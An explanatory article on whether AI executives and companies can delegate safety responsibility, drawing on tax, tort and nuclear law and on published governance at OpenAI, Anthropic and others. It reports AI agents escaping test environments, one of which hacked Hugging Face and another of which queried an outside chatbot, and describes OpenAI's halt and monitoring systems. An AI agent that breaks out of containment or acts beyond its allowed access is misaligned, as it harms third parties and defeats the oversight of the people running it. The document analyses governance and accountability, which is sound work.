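# Non-delegation of safety responsibility for AI systems

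## Tasks, duties and liability: what can be handed over

Non-delegation of safety responsibility is the principle that whoever is in charge of a dangerous activity stays answerable for its safety after giving the safety work to somebody else. Older versions of the principle exist in workplace safety, medicine and tax law. In artificial intelligence, it concerns the people who can decide to train, release, keep running or stop a system, and whom nobody inside the company can overrule. These people rarely test a model themselves. They rely on deputies, outside auditors, subsidiaries and written procedures, and they can point to any of these when something goes wrong, but whether that helps them depends on what they handed over.

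In a hypothetical case, a company that trains some of the most capable AI models releases an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself. The chief executive, who has final authority, approves the release on the advice of the chief safety officer. An outside firm tested a version of the agent without internet tools for two weeks. A wholly owned subsidiary, which is a legally separate company, runs the product. Staff followed the parent company's published safety framework, which describes the risks it tests for, its danger thresholds and what it does when a model reaches them. The chief safety officer received a staff memo warning that the agent might break into other people's systems, but did not pass it on. After the release, the agent breaks into a hospital network and causes $200 million of damage.

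Real agents have done something close to this. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped an offline test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The hypothetical chief executive can offer four defences: the chief safety officer, whose job was to judge the danger, advised release; independent testers examined the agent beforehand; a subsidiary ran the product, so the hospital should sue the subsidiary; and staff did everything the published framework required. All four are reasonable to raise, but they differ in what was handed over. The chief safety officer and the testers took over work. The subsidiary, if that defence succeeds, took over a legal duty. In the fourth defence nothing was handed over, because a chief executive who cites the framework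 is arguing that the company met its duty, not that it passed the duty on.

### Five things that "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed how slippery the word is with a tale about a drunken sea captain, the starting point of *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for his passengers. Through his drinking he was responsible for the loss of the ship, and a court could then find him responsible for the deaths. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, turned Hart's scheme into a method for tracing accidents that involve AI. They separate causing an event, having a role with its tasks and duties, being liable in law, and being morally responsible. For working out what a chief executive can hand over, it helps to cut the role into smaller pieces and keep five things apart:

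- Doing a task. The outside testers ran the tests.
- Having the power to decide. The chief executive could release the agent or hold it back, and the testers could not.
- Owing a duty. The law, or morality, requires this person or company to see to it that something does or does not happen.
- Being legally liable. A court or regulator can make this person or company pay, or can punish them.
- Taking the blame. Other people think worse of this person for what happened, whatever a court decides.

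Ordinary people recognise some of these differences. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI advice in bail decisions, participants assigned more task, authority, power and obligation to humans than to AI systems, but similar levels of cause, blame and liability to both. The law, however, does not hold AI systems liable. An AI system can have tasks, as Porter and colleagues explain, but it is not a legal person anywhere, so it cannot owe a duty or pay damages.

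Delegation, in its plainest sense, is giving another person or body a task, with or without the power and money to carry it out. Some definitions are much broader. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability in what it calls intelligent delegation. That definition suits the paper's purpose of designing rules for AI agents that pass work to one another and to people, but it suits questions of liability badly because it assumes that responsibility is transferred, which is the point in dispute. A chief executive who gives a safety officer a title and no power to stop a release has certainly delegated something, but it is an open question whether any responsibility went with it.

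### A late tax return

Tax filing is an everyday example of the split between a task and liability for it. Robert Boyle became executor of his mother's will in 1978 and hired a lawyer, who told him that the estate had to file a federal tax return but not by when. Boyle gave the lawyer all the records, contacted him several times during the spring and summer of 1979, and was told that the return would be filed with time to spare. The lawyer had left the deadline off his calendar. The return was three months late, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) charged the estate a penalty of $17,124.45. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the penalty.

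Boyle had handed his lawyer the task of filing, and with it the practical decision of when to file. He kept the duty, and the liability that went with it, because Congress had placed the duty on the executor. Lawyers call a duty non-delegable when its holder stays liable if nobody meets it, even after engaging a competent person to do so. The justices accepted that trusting the lawyer may have been reasonable as between the two men, but that did not change what the executor owed under the statute. Justice Brennan, concurring, thought Boyle was also partly to blame because he had failed to use ordinary care in keeping an eye on the estate.

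The Tax Adviser's *Boyle rule applies to e-filed returns* reports that courts have since applied the rule to electronic filing. A taxpayer who signs a return that the IRS itself prepared also remains responsible for its correctness, under *Returns prepared or executed by the Commissioner or other Internal Revenue Officers* in the 2008 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. The holder of a duty may still be able to recover money from a careless delegate, but that claim is separate from what the state can collect from the holder. In NBC DFW's *Woman Fights Tax Preparer Over Huge Return Mistake*, a retired teacher got her preparer to admit the error and agree to pay the penalties, but she was still the one responsible to the IRS.

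The justices in *Boyle* also accepted that a client may rely on an accountant or lawyer for advice on a matter of substance, such as whether any tax is due, since most clients could not spot a mistake and there would be little point in hiring an expert whom one then had to check. A deadline is different, because anyone can look it up. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who asks "Is this agent safe to release?" is asking for expert judgement and may have some excuse for trusting the answer. "Did the testers examine the version we are about to release?" is more like the deadline, because it takes no training to ask. *Boyle* concerned one penalty in the tax code and no court has to extend it to AI, but its distinction between what needs an expert and what needs only a question is useful here.

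### Where blame goes

Blame is much easier to shift than a legal duty. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four. One player could divide 20 points evenly, five each, or choose an unfair split that gave nine each to that player and a partner and one each to the other two. The player could also hand the choice to the partner. One of the two losers could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others. Players who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points to punishment on average. When players handed over the choice and the partner chose unfairly, they lost 1.31 and the partner lost 3.96. Players seem to have anticipated this, since 17% handed over the choice when nobody could punish them and 56% did when somebody could. Handing the choice to a die reduced punishment by less. Players lost 2.98 points after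 an unfair roll, against 4.64 for choosing the unfair split directly.

The game is not a perfect match for a chief executive who follows a deputy's advice, because the executive has kept the decision. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) is a closer match. Participants saw decision-makers who followed a human's advice as less responsible than those who followed an AI's, but did not punish them any less.

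When an AI agent is involved in causing harm, people assign it much of the blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On a scale of 0 to 100, average blame was 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user. A later experiment added a developer who had either skipped the security tests or seen the results and released the system anyway. Participants judged the developer about as harshly in both versions. With the developer added, ratings of the user fell, while ratings of the AI stayed about the same.

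Since the AI cannot pay damages, a court has to assign that blame to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in accidents involving generative AI, and 36% of them put some of the fault on the AI itself. After learning that an AI is not a legal person, many moved at least part of that share to the victim or the user instead of assigning it all to the company that deployed the system. This happened in 27% to 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts. By contrast, in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people held a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. It is therefore hard to predict how a jury would decide the hospital's case. But in a state where jurors divide up the fault, the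 hospital could lose money because of their intuitions even if the law of duty is entirely on its side.

### The company and the people who run it

A company is a legal person, separate from everyone who works for it. It can own property, owe duties, break them and pay damages. Its chief executive, its chief safety officer and any subsidiary are also separate legal persons, so a rule that binds one of them does not necessarily bind the others.

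California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, places its main duties on the "large frontier developer". According to the text in the AGORA archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025), this is a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with its affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year. It must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If it does not, it owes a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the state attorney general can sue to collect it. The company owes the penalty even if its chief executive personally approved the breach. SB 53 would do little for the hospital, because the law is aimed at "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1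 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The hospital would have to sue for its $200 million under older and more general law.

The lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in also targets only the company. The attorney general sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and make it give up profits. Private claimants sometimes sue executives too. The parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). Being named in a complaint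 does not prove that a chief executive is liable, but it does mean they need their own defence.

In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026), an entrepreneur who has invested in Anthropic and xAI, points out that an AI executive who misstates revenue to investors can be held personally accountable, while one who releases a dangerous system leaves the company to pay. His claim that nothing yet holds the people at the top personally accountable is too strong, since officers can be liable for wrongs they took part in, but his contrast with financial reporting is fair.

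### Three kinds of proceeding, four degrees of fault

The break-in could lead to three kinds of proceeding, and one does not rule out another. In a civil claim the hospital sues for its losses, usually for negligence. It must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused harm of the kind the duty was meant to prevent. In a regulatory action a public authority enforces a rule, typically by seeking a penalty or an order to change something, and it may not need to identify a victim. In a criminal case a prosecutor must normally prove a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, and an individual who is convicted can go to prison. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told The San Francisco Standard in 2025 that his office could seek fines and bring criminal charges over ChatGPT's risks to children, depending on the allegations.

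Across all three, the rule in question sets how much fault the accuser has to show.

| Degree of fault | What the accuser must show | What the two-week test is worth as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The defendant's product or activity caused the harm in a way the rule covers. Care is beside the point. | Nothing as an excuse |
| Negligence | A reasonable person in the same position would have taken more care. | Something, if it was reasonable to rely on the test |
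| Recklessness | The defendant knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason. | A lot, unless the defendant knew what the test had left out |
| Intent | The defendant meant to cause the harm or, in many legal systems, knew that it would follow. | Little needed, since nobody wanted the break-in |

This choice of standard decides most of the argument over the four defences. Under strict liability the company can still dispute that its product was defective or caused the damage, and the test may be evidence on those points, but proving that it was careful is no defence. Boyle's penalty shows the same effect on a smaller scale. He had to prove that his late filing did not result from carelessness, reckless indifference or intent, and he lost. The government never suggested that he had been reckless, so if the statute had required it to prove recklessness, he would have won on the same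 facts.

In the invented case, the memo matters most when the charge is recklessness. The chief executive never saw it, so the charge against them personally looks weak. The chief safety officer did see it and is in a much worse position. The company may be too, because some legal systems treat a company as knowing what its senior officers know, though they differ on how senior and how directly involved the officer has to be. A standard that requires actual knowledge has the awkward effect of making a chief executive safer if memos like this one never arrive. Negligence removes most of that advantage, because the court can also consider what the chief executive ought to have found out.

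## Who has the final say in a frontier AI company

The hospital's complaint against the hypothetical chief executive assumes that the chief executive could have refused to release the agent and that the refusal would have held. That is a premise of the hypothetical case, but at a real company the hospital would have to prove it, and the chief executive's job title is weaker evidence than one might expect.

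Final authority is the power to decide whether to train an AI system, release it, keep it running or stop it, without anyone inside the company being able to overrule the decision. Different people can hold this power for different decisions. For example, an engineer may be able to stop a model that only the chief executive can release. A group, such as a board of directors, can also hold final authority.

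The easiest way to find out who has the final say is to imagine a disagreement just before a release, then ask whose decision takes effect and whether anyone inside the company can reverse it before the release goes ahead. The test has to concern a single decision because nearly every board can dismiss its chief executive. If that power counted as overruling, the test would name the board at almost every company. But dismissing the chief executive after a release does not undo it. A board that can cancel the release itself has a much stronger claim to the final say.

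### Four hard cases

Suppose a chief executive has accepted every recommendation of a safety committee for three years. The committee has a great deal of influence, but the chief executive still has final authority, because a refusal would have taken effect on any of those occasions. This is true even if the chief executive cannot judge the science, though that may make it reasonable to trust the committee, which matters when assessing fault.

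A committee that can veto launches holds part of the final authority, even if it has never used the veto. It cannot launch a model itself, but a launch needs its consent, so if it knew of a danger and stayed silent, it could have prevented the harm. An unused veto may mean that every model was safe or that nobody dared to object. Its strength depends on whether the committee hears about releases in time to object and whether the person it would block can remove its members. If the chief executive can replace the committee at short notice, the veto provides almost no check.

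A controlling shareholder who holds no office can elect new directors, who can appoint a new chief executive, who can withdraw the model. This lets the shareholder choose who decides, but it is too slow to affect an imminent release. If the directors simply do what the shareholder tells them, however, the shareholder has the final say despite holding no office. Under British company law, a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow is a shadow director.

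The definition excludes a government that can suspend a model but is outside the company, much as a health inspector can close a restaurant without running its kitchen. If official silence counted as a decision, a developer could pass responsibility to an agency that had never looked at the model. A regulator that had to approve each release in advance would be more like the committee with a veto, although the company would still have chosen to apply.

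### OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their decision rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in July 2026. Each company divides decision-making power as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel | Internal experts, who draft a risk report and collect comments on it |
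| Who decides | The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | The chief executive together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy |
| Who can overrule | The board, which has a Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in one situation; otherwise they hear of the decision afterwards |
| Who can stop a running model | In research, a researcher or an automatic monitor; after release, staff with separate takedown tools | The policy's governance section gives nobody this task by name |

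OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend a release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards too weak. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without it, since the group has no power to "filibuster". Company policy therefore leaves the decision to the chief executive, with the group as an advisory committee. The chief executive may designate someone else to decide, but can presumably revoke the designation and so keeps final authority.

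The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI's board reverse a decision or order a different one. The Safety and Security Committee began by making recommendations, and became an independent oversight committee of the board under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, reports that under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release. Only the nonprofit can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them.

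On paper, OpenAI's chief executive does not have final authority over a release, because the committee can block it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for information had held up models on many other occasions. He recalled no pushback. This testimony is better evidence of the committee's power than an organisation chart, but the reasons for the delays are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has ever stopped something the company badly wanted.

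Not For Private Gain questions whether the committee can do its job. Its members are part-time, and there is no public sign that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the corporation's board, so most of the people who could overrule the company also directed it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how a model moves towards release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. A model moves up only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Who approves staff use deserves as much attention as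 who approves public release, because a model used by staff can reach the internet, OpenAI's Slack messages and its source code.

OpenAI's documents are hard to reconcile. In September 2026, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, the Preparedness Framework still described the company as it was before the restructuring, although OpenAI had promised an update in August. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet California's SB 53 and the EU's rules, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the Californian law. For EU purposes, it gives the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversight of systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. For deployment decisions, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive decides. The Irish board can therefore have oversight on paper of a decision that the chief executive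 makes.

### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that follow from it. The clause has no rule for a disagreement between them. Since the officer's duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions, the natural reading is that either can block a plan. How strong a check this is depends on who can dismiss the officer, which the governance section does not specify. It does require complaints about the officer's conduct to reach at least one board member.

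The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with the power to appoint members of Anthropic's board, normally receive the decision and the risk report after the two executives have approved them. Their consent is required when marginal risk plays a major part in the decision. A company argues from marginal risk when it says that its own models add little danger because rivals' models already pose the same danger. The rule adds a check where a developer is most likely to rationalize a risky decision. Risk reports come every three to six months instead of with each new model, though Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers, but neither power lets the Trust veto a release.

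Anthropic recommends that all developers adopt controls to keep even the chief executive from getting around the internal policy on how people may use the models, once AI can do the work of a developer's entire research staff or dramatically speeds up AI progress. This goes further than Anthropic's own rules, and Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry recommendations if other developers don't. Such controls would be a real limit on final authority if the chief executive could not order an engineer to switch them off.

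### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

For the other three developers, ownership and hierarchy give the clearest clues to who has the final say. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta had set conditions for halting both development and deployment, while xAI had set them only for deployment. All three had provisions on accountability. Meta's policy is "we will stop development" if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the danger cannot be reduced. This is a voluntary commitment by the company, and it does not specify who would give the order.

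At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg probably has the final say, since he is both chief executive and controlling shareholder. His votes can replace directors who try to reverse a release, so Meta comes close to having a single final decision-maker, whatever its internal procedures. Elon Musk has a similar position at xAI, which he founded and controls. Google DeepMind is part of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, so its head, Demis Hassabis, has superiors who can overrule a release. In a lawsuit over a Gemini model, a court would have to look above him to find the final decision-maker.

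### Stopping a model that is already running

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research agent, working on a training task involving search, found a gap in its restricted environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reported that monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI had expected it to stop automatically. When it did not, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to the company's account in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

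OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system that the company introduced in November. Each research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) explains that once a monitor orders a stop, Control Room refuses every later request from that job. The model's output ends within 35 seconds, a delay caused by stored copies of earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, all requests fail. The researcher's own program may keep running, but it can do little harm without the model.

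This design fixes the mechanical half of the September problem, because stopping no longer depends on each job's code. It does not fix the other half, uncertainty about whether to stop, because the 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitoring program gives the order.

Either a researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Spreading that power widely is sensible, since a mistaken stop usually does far less harm than a missed one. But a colleague with more power may let the work resume, so the final say belongs to whoever can authorise a restart. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the work is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says a developer should have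 such documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Whoever approves these documents has much of the control over which work continues. Control Room covers only research, so for a released product like the invented agent, the hospital would need to know who controlled the separate takedown tools.

### Commitment 8 and internal audit

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Commitment 8 requires signatories to state in writing who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who gives assurance that the company's processes are adequate. The company must also give these people suitable resources. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) explains that the assurance results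 must go to the board or an equivalent body. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

Commitment 8 leaves open who should have the final say. A company whose chief executive decides alone can satisfy it by assigning the four roles properly. The commitment is still useful to outsiders, because a company that has named the overseer of a risk in writing will find it harder to argue later that nobody in particular was in charge.

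Internal audit is one way to provide the assurance. Internal auditors check whether an organisation's controls work, and they report directly to the board, which is meant to stop the managers they examine from controlling what the board hears. Unlike a safety team, an internal audit team should not help build the safeguards or advise on release, so that it is free to criticise both.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, audits of the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, and audits of governance, meaning who may decide, how warnings reach senior managers and what controls exist on overrides. They judge model audits the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date. Governance audits are cheap, disrupt releases least and stay valid longest, because companies change their decision rules less often than their models. For example, an auditor could check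 whether the right person signed each of the last ten releases before launch and had the safety panel's report when signing.

Gomez and colleagues note in passing that independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founder. If the founder also controls the board, reporting to the board means reporting to the founder. They also found little evidence in late 2025 that existing checks on frontier developers extended to governance. Anthropic now commissions an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its own main procedures. This is close to a governance audit, but it doesn't assess whether the company's decisions were good.

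### What would prove who decided

The person with formal authority over a decision may not be the one who makes it in practice if the question never reaches them. OpenAI's July break-in is an example. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June the company's responders connected suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The responders' advice helped keep the evaluation going, whatever authority the written rules gave the chief executive or the board. It is not public whether the Safety and Security Committee knew of the earlier containment failures. Those at the top still had final authority, because they could have stopped the work had they asked about it, but they may not have known what the responders knew.

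For the same reason, a court or regulator would want more than the published policy. Past overrides are the best evidence of who has the final say, because they show whose view prevails in a disagreement. Kolter's two formal delays are stronger evidence than any number of unanimous approvals. Informal influence is harder to trace, though. If someone shelves a release after a phone call, that decision may never appear in a list of overrides.

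Minutes can show what the decision-makers knew and whether anybody proposed waiting, but people who expect a lawsuit write them carefully, so it helps to check them against drafts and messages from the same week. A sign-off identifies who approved a release, but whether it amounted to a decision depends on whether the signer ever withheld a signature and whether the release could have gone ahead without it. At OpenAI, for example, a release could formally proceed without the Safety Advisory Group's approval. Access records are harder to embellish afterwards because they show who could actually restart a job or withdraw a product.

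Records of who controls the money may be the best routine evidence of who has the final say. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership is responsible for funding the safety work that the framework requires. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees whether the company's Responsible Scaling Policy has enough resources, which is a weaker power than having a budget. A safety officer who needs permission to pay for another month of testing can only recommend a delay.

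In the invented case, the hospital's lawyers should therefore find out who chose two weeks for the outside test. If the chief safety officer asked for six and the chief executive would pay for only two, the chief executive made the decision in practice as well as formally. If the chief safety officer chose two weeks and the chief executive never asked why, the chief executive still had final authority, and the dispute is then about how much someone with that authority is obliged to ask.

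## Duties an organisation keeps when others do the work

The hospital can also sue the company, and then the chief executive's own carelessness matters less than whether the company is liable for harm caused by the people it hired. An employer usually has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and it usually doesn't cover harm caused by independent contractors.

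Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* uses a shop to explain the difference between an employee and an independent contractor. The clerk, whose hours and pay the owner sets, is an employee. The electrician who comes to fix the lights is an independent contractor, with their own hours, fees and tools. If the electrician carelessly starts a fire that spreads next door, the neighbour normally has to sue the electrician, not the shop owner. The standard US statement of this rule is in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of case law, which the Iowa Supreme Court quoted in *Van Fossen v. MidAmerican* (available on FindLaw). The rule follows from the idea that people are liable for their own carelessness. An owner who picked a competent electrician was not careless, but an owner who picked an obviously incompetent one may have been.

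In the invented case, the chief safety officer corresponds to the clerk and the outside testing firm to the electrician. The company may therefore avoid paying for the testers' mistakes, unless it owed the hospital a non-delegable duty.

### A brake failure in California

In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a California Supreme Court case, Ramona Rath's brakes failed and she hit Kathleen Maloney's car from behind as Maloney waited at a traffic light. Three months earlier, a mechanic had overhauled the brakes and fitted a hydraulic hose badly, so that it rubbed against a wheel until it burst. Rath had no warning, and only a mechanic could have spotted the fault.

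The judges agreed that Rath had not been careless. They also refused to make drivers strictly liable for brake failures. This accident was simple, but in another, a brake light might fail as well, or a pedestrian might stumble on broken pavement and make a driver swerve into a speeding car. It would then be unclear who was strictly liable to whom. Chief Justice Traynor thought only the legislature could write a full set of rules for deciding this.

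Rath still lost, because her duty to keep the brakes in good order was non-delegable. As the car's owner, she benefited most from its use. She chose the mechanic, and could have insisted on one able to pay for mistakes or asked for a promise to reimburse her. Her insurance could spread the cost, and working brakes mattered greatly to the public.

The companion case, *Clark v. Dziabas*, shows how a non-delegable duty differs from strict liability. The California Supreme Court (1968) gave another car owner the chance to prove that his brakes were already defective when he bought the car and that a reasonable inspection would not have revealed the defect. If he could prove this, neither he nor his mechanics had been careless, so he had not breached his duty. A non-delegable duty makes an owner liable for his mechanics' carelessness as well as his own, but someone must still have been careless.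 If a developer and its testers all took reasonable care and the agent broke into the hospital anyway, this doctrine would not make the developer liable.

### A swimming lesson in Essex

In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulty during a school swimming lesson and suffered a serious brain injury. Essex County Council was responsible for the school but did not employ the swimming teacher or the lifeguard, whom a contractor had supplied. Two lower courts rejected the girl's argument that the council owed her a non-delegable duty, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously revived it in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). The judges did not decide whether anyone had been careless, since no court had yet established the facts.

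Lord Sumption asked whether the council only had to be careful in what it did itself, or had to see that whoever did the work was careful. He found that outside the cases about highways and hazards, duties of the more demanding kind shared five features:

1. The claimant is especially vulnerable or depends on the defendant for protection. Children and patients are the main examples, and prisoners and care home residents probably qualify too.
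2. The two sides already had a relationship before anything went wrong. It put the claimant in the defendant's care, and it implies that the defendant took on a duty to protect the claimant. The girl was in her school's charge during school hours.
3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant carries out that duty. Neither the girl nor her parents could choose who taught her to swim.
4. The defendant handed a contractor part of that same duty, along with the care and control of the claimant that went with it. Here that was the teaching and supervision of the children.
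5. The contractor was careless in doing that job, and not in something incidental to it.

The duty allowed the council to hire a contractor. Lord Sumption quoted a 1938 case about a coal mine, in which Lord Macmillan said that an owner without technical training must appoint somebody else to manage safety but keeps the duty. Similarly, handing over the work may be the only sensible choice for a chief executive who cannot judge an AI agent's dangers.

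The hospital would struggle to meet Lord Sumption's conditions, since it was never in the AI developer's care and may never have dealt with the company. The conditions apply much more readily to some organisations that use AI. For example, a school that hands part of its teaching to an AI tutoring company could be liable if that company is careless towards the school's pupils.

### Dangerous work

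Lord Sumption set aside a second group of cases, in which a contractor does exceptionally hazardous work. He thought many of them drew arbitrary lines between ordinary and extraordinary hazards and might need re-examination. American courts more freely treat hazardous work as a reason to hold the hirer liable. Under the Restatement, as *Leo Parsons v. Amerada Hess Corporation* explains, someone who hires a contractor for inherently dangerous work can be liable even after choosing the contractor carefully and leaving the method entirely to them. The California Supreme Court listed several other categories of non-delegable duty in *Maloney*.

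| Restatement section | When the person who hires a contractor keeps the duty | Would it help the hospital? |
|---|---|---|
| 416 and 427 | The work carries a special danger, or creates an unreasonable risk unless somebody takes special precautions | Possibly, if running the agent counts as such work. Testing it probably does not |
| 423 | The activity threatens death or serious injury unless equipment is carefully maintained | Possibly, if an agent that can disable a hospital threatens lives |
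| 424 | A statute or regulation requires specified safeguards to protect others | Only if the law in question was meant to protect victims like the hospital. SB 53 is aimed at far larger disasters |
| 428 | A public authority imposed the duty when it granted a franchise, meaning permission to run a business such as a public utility | No, unless the developer needs such permission |

The kind of loss matters as well. Sections 416 and 423 are about bodily danger, while much of the hospital's $200 million may be lost income and the cost of rebuilding computers. The American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, has separate sections in its *Torts Concluding Provisions* for non-delegable duties that involve physical harm and those that do not. A patient hurt when the network went down would have an easier argument than the hospital would for its financial losses.

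### Nuclear operators

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) states that the licensee, meaning whoever has permission to run a nuclear plant, keeps the prime responsibility for safety throughout the plant's life, and that "this responsibility cannot be delegated". Designers, manufacturers and contractors have responsibilities of their own, but neither these nor the existence of a regulator reduces the licensee's. An operator without a licence is still responsible for safety.

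Article 9 of the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) obliges each member state to ensure that prime responsibility for a nuclear installation's safety rests with the licence holder and that the holder meets it. The treaty binds governments, which must impose the duty through their own law. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014) is more explicit. It requires national law to make the responsibility non-delegable and to have it cover the work of contractors and subcontractors where that work might affect safety. The licence holder must also make sure these firms have the people and skills they need.

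A nuclear operator can pay another firm to do the welding, but it must keep some knowledge in-house. Guidance from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, describes a "design authority" within the licensee's organisation, which knows the plant's design and the reasons for believing it safe. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to employ people who could read an outside test report and notice, for example, that the agent had no internet tools during the test.

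The nuclear rule is clear partly because a licence identifies one responsible organisation and the regulator can suspend that licence. SB 53 requires no licence. The nuclear rule also works before an accident, because a regulator can act when a contractor is badly supervised, without waiting for a victim to sue.

### Do the reasons fit a frontier developer?

The case for these duties rests on four premises: the organisation controls the risk, it benefits from the activity, it is better able to pay than its contractor, and the people exposed to the risk cannot protect themselves.

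Control is the easiest premise to establish. A frontier developer chooses its testers, the version they see and how long they have, and it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. It has much less control over a model that anyone can download, or over a customer who gives an agent passwords it should not have. In the swimming case, however, Lord Sumption was concerned with control over the child, not the pool, so on his view controlling the dangerous thing is not enough.

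The benefit premise is weaker, because customers also gain from AI agents. Some developers are also trying to leave customers with the risk. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. That clause may decide whether the provider or its customer pays, but the hospital never agreed to it. Lord Blackburn made the same point in 1881 about private agreements between a duty holder and a contractor.

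The main question is how vulnerable the hospital was. It could not inspect the agent, choose its testers or veto its release, but it has its own security staff and did not rely on the developer as a child relies on a school. The High Court of Australia took a broader view of vulnerability in a case about a fire that spread from a port authority's property. It considered people outside the premises especially vulnerable because they had no control over the danger inside. The hospital fits that description well, but the case was about land, and a court would have to extend it to software. English courts have not followed Australia in making the old rule on escaping hazards part of negligence.

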